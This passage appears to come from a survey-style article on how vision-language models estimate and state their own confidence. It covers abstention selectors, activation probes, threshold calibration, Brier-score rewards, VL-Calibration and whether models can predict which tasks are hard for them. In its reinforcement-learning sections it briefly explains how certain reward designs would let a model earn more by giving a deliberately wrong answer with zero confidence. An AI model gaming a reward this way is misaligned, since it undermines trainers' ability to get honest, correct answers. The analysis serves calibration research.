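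| VizWiz (blind people's phone photos) | 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro gets 94.3% of that test right without abstaining, which makes the 95% less impressive. On questions about photos taken by blind people, about nine in ten go unanswered even when the limit is one error in five. The advantage is also smaller at looser limits. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, o3's average coverage over seven limits from 1% to 30% rose only from 16.6% to 17.5%.

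Most of the gain over using correctness alone comes from adding the score for the crop's location. With Pixel-Reasoner, this raised average coverage from 24.1% to 27.0%, and adding the third score didn't raise it further.

SIEVES costs less than checking agreement among several answers. On average, generating one answer to each of 100 questions cost $1.85, and the SIEVES selector added less than a cent. Generating five answers to each question, to check their agreement, cost $9.83. Agreement covered more of V* Bench than SIEVES at 5% risk (59% against 43%), but it covered none of HR-Bench-8k at 1% risk, where SIEVES covered 5%. Weighting each of the five answers by its SIEVES score gave the highest coverage on both benchmarks, at 69% and 18% respectively.

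### Probes that catch misread text

With an open model, a selector can use the activations directly. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) did this for questions about text in images and videos, where a model might read "50 mph" as "60 mph". For each layer, they averaged the activations over the answer's tokens and trained a small neural network to predict whether the answer was right. The networks for the five best layers then voted on whether to answer. The best layers were mostly in the middle of the model.

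Each method's score is how often it made the right decision, either answering when the model was right or declining when it was wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes averaged 75% over four datasets. A vision-language model fine-tuned to judge the answers got 72%, answer probability 67% and agreement 65%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain got only 43%, because the model almost never said it. With Gemma 3 12B, the probes averaged 73% and agreement 71%. On one of the four datasets, agreement beat every probe.

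Yao and colleagues also covered text with white boxes, added noise to the images and asked about text that wasn't there. The probes usually made better decisions on these altered questions than on the original ones, without retraining. The researchers infer that the probes detect a general form of uncertainty. But if nearly every answer about covered text is wrong, a probe that nearly always declines to answer will also score well, so the probes would need to be compared with that simple policy.

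The probes did worse on datasets they weren't trained on. With Qwen, probes trained on charts, maps and web pages made the right decision only 54% of the time on the other three datasets, compared with 68% for agreement. Probes trained on the most varied dataset were right 67% of the time with both models, while agreement was right 63% of the time with Qwen and 69% with Gemma.

A good probe can still discard many correct answers if its threshold is wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) used a probe to replace some of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers with "none of the above". At its default threshold, the probe caught 92% of the unanswerable questions but also discarded 298 correct answers. With a threshold chosen to lose at most 0.5% of the answerable questions, it caught 74% and discarded 8 correct answers.

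### Whether a selector gives a model self-knowledge

The SIEVES selector uses only information available to an outside observer, and it works on models it wasn't trained on. Its estimates of which answers are reliable are therefore not the answering model's own. The combined system can identify which answers to withhold even if the answering model can't.

Probes are better candidates for measuring what a model knows about its own perception, because they read the model's activations. But a probe may learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested this on medical images with five open models. On all three datasets, a classifier given only the question was better at ranking answers by likely correctness than a probe trained on everyday photos. Retraining the probe on medical questions improved it, but the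 question-only classifier achieved much of the same gain over the original probe.

The better of their two retrained probes still added information beyond the question in every model. This doesn't prove privileged access, because a fair outsider would also see the image. In another test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the medical images in one dataset with unrelated photos and picked out the answers that stayed the same, which suggests that the image hadn't mattered. The self-check was less confident in those answers, but none of the trained probes were.

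### When the images change

Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds held up reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset. In practice, the images may change after someone has set the threshold. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames per video and then with 6. He accepted answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71:

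| Questions | Coverage, all frames → 6 | Risk, all frames → 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Why or how something happened | 57% → 40% | 5.3% → 2.5% |
| Order of events | 53% → 40% | 17.0% → 7.5% |
| What is visible | 81% → 81% | 7.4% → 13.6% |
| All | 63.7% → 53.7% | 9.4% → 9.3% |

Median confidence was 0.9 with both sets of frames. When the model lost two-thirds of its frames, its accuracy without a threshold fell by 3.8 points and its average stated confidence fell by 3.2, so its confidence fell about as much as it should have. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that the model doesn't know when it lacks evidence, but he also notes that many questions may need only a few frames.

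His test of answer probability gives better evidence of overconfidence. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while its average answer probability fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%.

Although overall risk was steady, it rose for some types of question and fell for others. For questions about what is visible, coverage stayed the same and risk nearly doubled, though only from 6 errors to 11. A system that received mostly such questions would have become less reliable without declining any more of them.

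A threshold can also be too strict. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose one on a single dataset, scoring 1 point for a correct answer and −2 for an error, and applied it to o3 on all five tests. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, and the correctness-only selector averaged 6.6. But o3 got 82% of HR-Bench-8k right, so answering everything would have earned 82 − 2 × 18 = 46 points there, compared with 17.9 for SIEVES. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, where o3 got 58.7% right, answering everything would have lost about 24 points, while SIEVES gained 7.

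Khanmohammadi and colleagues found similar problems with medical images. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 cases where any were accepted. Thresholds chosen using labelled questions from the same dataset also led to errors above the limit on new questions in 14 of 36 cases. Small samples explain much of this unreliability. In the receipt example, 3 errors in 60 is an error rate of 5%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

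*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Khanmohammadi et al., 2026) describes a remedy, choosing the lowest threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate, not just the observed rate, stays within the limit. With thresholds chosen this way, the error rate exceeded the limit in only 1 of 20 cases. The guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones.

It also reduces coverage. With 1,000 labelled questions about medical scans and a 20% error limit, a probe trained on everyday photos could certify 6.8% of the five models' answers. Using half the labels to retrain the probe raised this to 37.6%. With only 500 labels, coverage for one model was 48.7% when all the labels were used to set the threshold, compared with 5.1% when half were used for retraining. At a 5% error limit, none of the methods could certify any answers.

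## Training a model to state how well it saw

Stated confidence predicts errors poorly in most models that haven't been trained to state it accurately, but training can improve it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Normally a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever confidence the model states, so the scoring doesn't reward accurate confidence.

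### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

Suppose a model reads the smeared digit on the receipt as a 7, and such readings are right 55% of the time:

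| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.143 |
| 55% | 0.798 | −0.303 | 0.303 |
| 20% | 0.360 | −0.040 | 0.180 |

If the true probability of being right is p and the model states a confidence of q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The choice of q affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. The model's average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

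Not every scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that accurately states 55% confidence would earn 0.55 − 0.69 = −0.14 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that came with several paragraphs of evidence, from which they had removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, with about the same accuracy. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46, so the improvement carried over only partly.

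The model trained with the reward also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. Leaving out this analysis raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore mattered much more than the written analysis.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

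A single number doesn't tell the user whether to take a better photo or check the arithmetic. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train vision-language models to describe the image, reason about it, answer, and then give two scores from 0 to 10, one for seeing and one for reasoning. They divide both by 10 and combine them with the harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

With v = 0.2 for seeing and r = 0.9 for reasoning, the harmonic mean is 0.36 / 1.1, or about 0.33. The ordinary average would be 0.55, which is too high if the model has probably misread the image. In their comparison, the harmonic mean gave an ECE of 0.098, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary average and 0.121 for the lower of the two scores.

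The combined number is the harmonic mean of the scores for seeing and reasoning, not the probability that both steps are right. If a model had independent 70% chances of seeing and reasoning correctly, it would do both 49% of the time, but the harmonic mean would be 70%. Training fits only the combined number to the accuracy of the answers, so a score of 0.2 for seeing doesn't necessarily mean the description has a 20% chance of being right.

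The seeing score needs its own training signal, because the training questions come with correct answers but not with correct descriptions of the images. Xiao and colleagues estimate visual certainty from two quantities:

- **Dependence on the image.** They hide a random 80% of the image patches and calculate how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. Their measure, the KL divergence, is zero if nothing changes. If a digit has a probability of 99% with the full photo and 20% with most of it hidden, the model is relying on the photo. "Facts" after "Nutrition" might get 99% either way.
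- **Indecision.** They calculate the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the model is torn between several words, as with the smeared 7 or 1.

Visual certainty is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second. They rescale it within each training batch to a value s between 0 and 1, and the full reward becomes

reward = c − 2 × (combined confidence − c)² − 0.4 × (v − s)²

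The rescaling sets each target relative to the rest of the batch, so a description of average certainty gets a target of 0.5 even if every description in the batch is right. Doubling the squared error also removes the guarantee that the best answer gets the highest reward. Ignoring the last term, a model with accurate confidence p gets an average reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a higher reward. The models don't seem to have exploited this much, since accuracy rose during training.

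A more serious weakness is that the signal measures whether the model relies on the image and is decisive, and a model can do both and still be wrong, for example by mistaking a form's print time for its date of issue. When Gemini 3 Pro judged whether 1,500 descriptions were correct, the signal separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75.

### What the training achieved

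Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them about mathematics and diagrams. The single-score method in the table is the one from Damani and colleagues:

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| 4B, single score | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| 4B, two scores, no visual signal | 70.1% | 0.68 | 0.164 |
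| 4B, two scores with visual signal | 71.5% | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| 4B, full method | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.55 | 0.401 |
| 8B, full method | 76.1% | 0.76 | 0.071 |

Most of the reduction in ECE came from the single-score reward. Asking for two scores made almost no difference until the seeing score had its own training signal, and that signal mainly improved discrimination. When the answer is wrong, the full method also increases the penalty by up to 10% for words in the description that have low visual certainty.

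To test visually unanswerable questions, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems about diagrams, and kept the text. The untrained 4B model's average confidence fell from 93% to 70%. After training with the single-score method, it fell from 94% to 53%, and with VL-Calibration, from 83% to 22%. The model never had to rate its confidence about a missing image during training, so it did not simply memorize this response. But a missing image is far easier to notice than a smeared digit.

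The confident errors that remain are consistent with the weakness of the training signal. Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 replies by hand and found that, among wrong answers with a combined confidence above 40%, the most common cause was a visual detail the model had misperceived or invented.

### Confidence and the reasoning before it

A model could achieve a low ECE by learning how accurate it usually is on each kind of task, without checking each answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence responds to the reasoning it has just written. They compared Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration training.

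Yang and colleagues began by replacing parts of the tested model's reply. They had another model write five alternative descriptions of each image, then compared the probabilities that the tested model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10 after reading different versions. They measured the differences using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and treated values up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. For the 4B model, replacing the description left confidence nearly unchanged in about 40% of cases before training and 82% to 90% after it. Replacing the reasoning left it nearly unchanged in 18% to 23% of cases before training and 34% to 48% after.

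These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The alternative descriptions were supposed to be consistent with the image and lead to the same answer. If two descriptions are both accurate, a model that reads them carefully should be equally confident with either. The comparison before and after training is also uneven. The trained model gives two scores, and Yang and colleagues average the changes in both. If a new description affects only the seeing score, averaging halves the measured change and makes it more likely to fall below 0.1. The increase was also much smaller with the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

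A later test in the same paper adds one false detail to each description, such as a wrong number or colour, and makes similar changes to the reasoning and the answer. For the 4B model, confidence was on average 5.9 points higher with the correct version than with the faulty one before training, and 5.3 points higher after training. For the 8B model, the difference was 8.4 points before training and 6.5 after. Confidence changed least when the error was in the description. Some of the errors may have been hard to spot, since a separate AI judge picked out the faulty description only 75.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

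The next test was **masking the reasoning**. Yang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to some or all of its description and reasoning when it stated its confidence, while leaving the answer visible. Confidence fell slightly as they masked up to 75% of the words, then rose when they masked everything. They define a grounding score as

grounding score = average confidence with the reasoning visible − average confidence with it masked

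If a model averages 84% with its reasoning visible and 86% with it masked, the score is −0.02. Training lowered the score from 0.043 to −0.012 for the 4B model and from 0.079 to −0.018 for the 8B model. The 4B model's score after training was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yang and colleagues interpret a score near zero to mean that a model doesn't take its reasoning into account when judging its confidence, but a model that assesses itself well could get the same score. Reading its reasoning might make a model more confident when the steps are sound and less confident when they are faulty, and the two effects could cancel. A perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Masking the reasoning doesn't change the answers, so accuracy stays the same, and a model that was perfectly calibrated in both conditions would score exactly zero, however much it learned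 from its reasoning. It would be better to measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well when the reasoning is masked.

Finally, Yang and colleagues looked at **moments of hesitation**, marked by phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the untrained 4B model's replies and 57.2% of the trained model's. The researchers cut each reply off just before the phrase and again after the sentence containing it, kept the final answer the same, and asked the model for its confidence both times. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49% for the trained one, and it did not consistently drop in either.

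So the trained model responded to hesitation more often than the untrained one, which doesn't fit the claim that training makes confidence less sensitive to reasoning. Confidence shouldn't always drop after hesitation, though, because rechecking can confirm an answer. For the trained model, the test measured only the reasoning score, so it provides little evidence of how well the model judged its own perception.

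### Could confidence still depend on perception?

A model's confidence may depend on what it sees even if it doesn't depend on the written reasoning. When Yang and colleagues mask the reasoning, the model still has the image, the question and its answer. It could judge directly from the photo whether the second digit is legible. Its confidence would then be informative even though masking the reasoning hardly changed it.

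Research on text models makes it plausible that a model could be trained to state how well it saw. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, the main model studied, evaluates its answer right after writing it, before anyone asks for a confidence rating. The model stores the result in its activations at the next token and retrieves it when asked. Blocking access to the question and answer while the model gave its rating had no more effect than a control. Blocking access to the stored evaluation changed up to about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for the control. The stored activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on answer probability together explained 10%. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length, information about confidence was also spread through the written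 reasoning.

Without this training, vision-language models' stated confidence appears to be a poor guide to how well they saw. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much six models' output probabilities changed. On questions about whether an object was present, the correlation between this change and stated confidence was close to zero in every model, so stated confidence gave almost no indication of whether an answer had depended on the relevant part of the image. Similarly, in Fauzan and Surya's fog tests, several models' stated confidence stayed high after their accuracy had collapsed.

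After VL-Calibration training, removing the image sharply lowers the model's confidence, so its confidence depends on the image in some way. But without an image the model also writes a different description and may give a different answer, so the drop could come from the missing image itself or from the changed text.

An experiment could separate the two by keeping the text fixed and changing only the image. Suppose the model has described the receipt and answered "$47.60". The researcher would keep every word of that reply and ask for confidence again with three altered photos:

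1. The second digit is blurred.
2. An equally large but irrelevant part of the receipt is blurred.
3. The photo is sharp, but the total now reads $41.60.

The researcher would run each request twice, once with the reasoning visible and once with it masked. If confidence falls for the blurred digit but not for the irrelevant blur, even with the reasoning masked, then confidence depends directly on the relevant part of the image. If confidence changes only when the researcher edits the description, it depends on the text. If neither change affects confidence, the model may be reporting its usual accuracy on such questions. The sharp $41.60 is the hardest case, because there is no blur to detect and the model has to compare the photo with its answer. The researcher would still have to check on ordinary replies whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, since a model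 can respond to the image without judging its own errors well.

*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on pairs of clear and noisy images and rewards it when its confidence differs between the two. But the model writes new reasoning for each image, and the paper measures confidence from token probabilities. To answer this question, the method would need to keep the text the same for both images and use the confidence the model states.

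### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked inside two text models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the source of inflated stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues replaced confident wrong answers with the correct ones, kept the cases where this lowered the model's preference for high ratings, and traced which components produced the difference.

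Most of the effect came from a small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the activations at each token. These components were in the middle and late layers, and many of them were the same across three sets of questions. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings in these cases.

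These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself has answered, whether or not it is true. In one example, Qwen had called Henry Feilden, a politician, an architect. Across such cases, replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high ratings. Replacing it with another plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", or something unrelated, such as "board game", lowered that preference about as much.

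Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations of the ten most important components to counteract this effect. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The improvement was smaller on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188. The same approach worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. None of these models reads images, so vision-language models may inflate their confidence differently.

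Correcting the model's stated confidence afterwards often works as well or better. Platt scaling, which uses labelled answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to accuracy, gave Llama an ECE of 0.008 on PopQA. A lower ECE does not mean that the model recognizes its errors better. With moderate changes to Llama's components, its ECE was 0.063 and its average squared error was 0.146. Stronger changes lowered the ECE to 0.020 but raised the squared error to 0.161. Squared error depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger changes probably made that separation worse.

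## Predicting which visual tasks will be hard

A company that wants to automate its paperwork has to choose which tasks to give a model before the model has answered anything. The model's confidence in each answer comes too late for this choice. It would help more if the model could predict that it will read receipts well but often miscount the boxes in warehouse photos.

Kim and Moon tested whether vision-language models can predict which visual tasks will be hard for them. They asked 27 open models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and six proprietary ones to predict their accuracy on 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects, reading charts and judging which of two things is nearer. All the models also answered the same 12,855 questions from 19 existing benchmarks, mostly with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

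Each prompt named one kind of task, defined it in a sentence and showed two example questions with their images. The model then predicted how many of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. The results cover the 11 kinds of task that rank models reliably and the 26 open models that followed the answer format.

### Level and order

The 26 open models predicted they would score 84% on average but scored 72%, and 23 of them overestimated themselves. This gap of about 12 points probably understates the usual overconfidence, because some models, mainly three from Mistral, predicted 0% for many kinds of task, often adding that they could not process images. Without those replies, the gap is about 16 points. The strongest proprietary models underestimated themselves, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

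A model can accurately predict its average score but be wrong about which tasks it will find hardest. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and scored 87%. But it predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in large photos, where it scored 94%, one of its best results.

To test separately whether models could rank tasks by difficulty, Kim and Moon compared seven kinds of task in pairs and checked whether each model predicted lower accuracy on the kind it did worse on. Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy counted for more. The open models' predictions were right in 52% of cases, about chance. Predictions based on the average accuracy of the other open models were right in 94%. More accurate models ranked the tasks no better than weaker ones. Other example questions in the prompt raised the score to between 58% and 68%, so 52% may be a little low because of the examples used,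 but the score stayed well below 94%.

When asked which of two kinds of task they would do better on, the open models chose correctly only 42% of the time. In 67% of their answers, they named whichever kind came first in the prompt. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this habit would pull the score towards 50% and can't explain why it is lower. The models probably scored below 50% because they wrongly expected to do better on reasoning tasks, such as visual mathematics, than on perception tasks, such as reading text and counting. Their predicted accuracy was 7 points higher on the reasoning tasks, but their actual accuracy was 10 points higher on the perception tasks.

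Among the proprietary models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 ordered the kinds better than the other models' average did (85% against 70%). When asked directly, it chose correctly 49% of the time.

The 94% draws on thousands of graded answers, while a model making a prediction sees only two examples, so the comparison isn't fair. The figure does show how predictable the order is. The models seem to have a little information about this order that they don't use when predicting their own performance. When asked about "a typical vision-language model", they gave answers that matched the general order of difficulty in 60% of pairs, compared with 46% when asked about themselves. The answers about a typical model also matched the model's own order slightly better than the answers about itself did.

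*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a similar result for text models predicting their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at +0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28.

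Reasoning corrects models' predictions of their overall accuracy more than their ranking of tasks by difficulty. Kim and Moon reran two open models with reasoning switched on. Qwen3.8-27B's predicted accuracy fell from 91% to 85%, while its actual accuracy rose from 84% to 87%. Its score for ordering pairs of tasks by difficulty rose from 21%, nearly the reverse of the true order, to 56%. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 64% to 78%, still below the 89% for the other models' average.

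The models also predicted how much accuracy they would lose under worse conditions. Every open model underestimated how much its counting accuracy would fall as the number of objects grew, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. Under blur and occlusion, most overestimated the loss, often predicting 0% accuracy. Part of this error concerns the test format rather than vision, because many of the questions were multiple choice and a model that saw nothing would still get some right by guessing.

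### Hard for every model, or hard for this one

Some tasks, such as visual mathematics, are hard for every model, so a model can predict that it will do badly on them without knowing its own strengths and weaknesses. Kim and Moon divided the variation in the open models' scores into three parts. The shared difficulty of the task accounts for 44%, the model's overall ability for 36%, and strengths and weaknesses particular to one model for the remaining 20%. That last part has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If all models had the same strengths, the limited number of questions would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, so most of the variation in that part reflects real differences between models.

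They isolate this part with a **partial correlation**. Here is an invented model with four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Other models' average | This model's accuracy | Accuracy residual | This model's prediction | Prediction residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 50% | 56% | +6 | 76% | +1 |
| Small text | 60% | 52% | −8 | 77% | −3 |
| Counting | 80% | 80% | 0 | 95% | +5 |
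| Left and right | 90% | 92% | +2 | 92% | −3 |

A residual is the distance from a fitted straight line. For accuracy, the line that best fits these four points happens to equal the other models' average. The model should therefore get 60% on small text, and its 52% leaves a residual of −8. For the predictions, the best line is 50 plus half the other models' average. That gives 80% for small text, and the prediction of 77% leaves −3. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of residuals:

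r = (6×1 + 8×3 + 0×5 − 2×3) / √(104 × 44) = 24 / 67.6 ≈ 0.35

Here 104 and 44 are the sums of the squared residuals. The invented model overestimates its own performance by 15 points on average, but this doesn't affect r because the fitted line accounts for it. Predictions that only followed the difficulty shared by all models would score zero. This model scores above zero mainly because it rated itself low on small text, where it is weaker than other models.

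Kim and Moon also replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves. If a model's own predictions reflect self-knowledge, they should score higher than the replacements.

### What appears once a model starts solving

The open models' own predictions had an average partial correlation of +0.12, compared with −0.01 for the borrowed ones. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. With other example questions, the average for the models' own predictions fell to between +0.02 and +0.05, so +0.12 may be too high.

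Kim and Moon then let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probabilities it gave to its own answers. These are the partial correlations:

| Signal | 26 open models, average | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction beforehand | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
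| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 | +0.78 | +0.49 |

The open models score +0.26 (interval +0.18 to +0.34), and 23 of the 26 are above zero. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions score −0.01, so the signal isn't a property of the questions. It doesn't come from reply length either.

The correlations for both open models are modest. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a model's particular strengths, and one of 0.12 for about 1%. Those strengths account for only a fifth of the overall variation in accuracy. The results for the two proprietary models are less certain than they look, because each is based on 11 kinds of task. With so few, a partial correlation for a single model has to exceed about 0.63 to be reliably different from zero, and only Luna's 0.78 does.

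The comparison also favours answer probability, which draws on questions the model has already tried. The confidence a model states right after answering is a fairer comparison, and it scored only +0.13. The model's output probabilities contain information that is missing from its stated confidence. The results were similar for photos of fog and low light, where answer probability was usually better than stated confidence for detecting errors.

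The same holds for lower resolution. Among the 16 models that use fewer visual tokens on smaller images, answer probability followed each model's particular loss of accuracy at +0.23. The figure for stated predictions was +0.13, with an interval that includes zero.

Getting models to put this signal into words has proved difficult. Kim and Moon trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after rereading five of its own unmarked answers. On degraded images, this training made its statements match its particular weaknesses better than training on other models' accuracy did. But another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did about as well when trained to read the same answers. An outsider could therefore get this information from the answers, so the result is no evidence of privileged access. Across kinds of task, neither model's statements showed the signal.

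### What past results teach

A model might learn its weaknesses from experience. Kim and Moon added to the prompt a record of earlier questions of the same kind, the model's answers, and whether each answer was correct. With 15 questions in the record, the average error of the predictions fell from 22 points to 12. When the record didn't show which answers were correct, the error fell only to 19 points, so the models could hardly tell from their answers alone how well they had done.

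The models could have kept their error to about 9 points by repeating the share of correct answers in the record, but they didn't. Miscounting wasn't the reason, because telling them the share helped no more than showing them the full record. When their predictions differed from the stated share, the predictions were too high 89% of the time. The models also followed records that, unknown to them, came from another model. Their predictions moved about 5 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records.

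Text models learn from failure in a similarly limited way. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model had an even chance of being able to do each job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cautious and learned to accept only about half the jobs, which raised its profits, but it didn't get better at predicting which jobs it would fail, as measured by AUROC.

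A record of past results is more useful when a program calculates the success rate. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds 50 graded tasks that resemble the current one and on which the model stated similar confidence, then calculates how often the model was right. It averages this rate with a new estimate that the model gives after reading some of those cases. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as checking agreement among ten sampled answers. Using another model's record usually worked too, except where the two models made different errors.

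Training changes the model itself and could in principle teach it something more general than a record does. Kim and Moon fine-tuned three open models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task left out of training. The models' average overestimates on these tasks, which had been 13 to 16 points, fell to about 2 points or less. When models were trained on another model's accuracy instead, their predictions moved towards that model's accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, underestimated its own accuracy by 7.5 points after training on a weaker model's results.

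So training taught the models how well they do overall, but it did not reliably teach them which kinds of task they do better on. Given two unfamiliar kinds, they picked the one they would do better on in 48% to 68% of cases, while going by the other models' average results gave the right answer in 94% to 96%. The partial correlation rose for only one of the three models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, and it rose just as much when that model trained on the results of another model with nearly opposite strengths.

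In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten text models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On topics left out of training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the true probability, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. But on questions far from the training data, the predictions mostly followed how concentrated a model's answers were on one option, so a model that reliably picks the same wrong option predicts success. This suggests that a model trained this way would not predict its own error when it consistently misreads a sharp image of a receipt.

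Reinforcement learning may work better than the supervised training that Kim and Moon used. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) rewarded text models for deciding correctly whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's decisions were right 87.8% of the time, and it still solved problems as well as before the training. But the study doesn't separate problems that are hard for everyone from the model's own weaknesses, so the model may have learned mainly to recognize the former.

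### Handing tasks to a stronger system

Shared difficulty is also useful for deciding what to delegate. Kim and Moon took 50 questions from each of the 11 kinds of task and simulated handing them to a system that makes no mistakes, starting with the kind for which a model predicted the lowest accuracy. They averaged the resulting accuracy over every possible number of questions handed off. The score is 0 for a random order, 1 for the order of the model's true accuracy and −1 for the reverse.

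The 26 untrained open models averaged 0.02, so following their advice was about as good as delegating at random. Ordering the tasks by the other models' average scored 0.84. These are the results for the three models that Kim and Moon trained:

| Order based on | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own predictions, untrained | 0.62 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| Own predictions, trained on own accuracy | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
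| Own predictions, trained on another model's accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Other models' average accuracy | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

GLM-4.6V-Flash improved far more from training on its own results than on another model's, but the opposite was true for Gemma. Across the three models, the average score was 0.59 after training on their own results and 0.49 after training on another model's. A difference across so few models is weak evidence that a model learns more about what to delegate from its own results than from another's.

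Answer probability didn't help much either. Ranking the kinds by it scored 0.11 with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all of them. It carries some information about a model's particular weaknesses, but not enough to make up for leaving out what is hard for every model. Someone dividing up the work would do better to look up how other models perform and grade a few of the model's own answers. With two graded answers per kind, the best combination of these two sources had an error of 7.5 points, compared with 22 points for the model's unaided prediction.

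### The same dispute about text models

Researchers disagree about whether text models know anything about their own abilities beyond which questions are hard for models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess how well it can answer a given question, in a way specific to that model and without trying to answer it. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six sets covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code.

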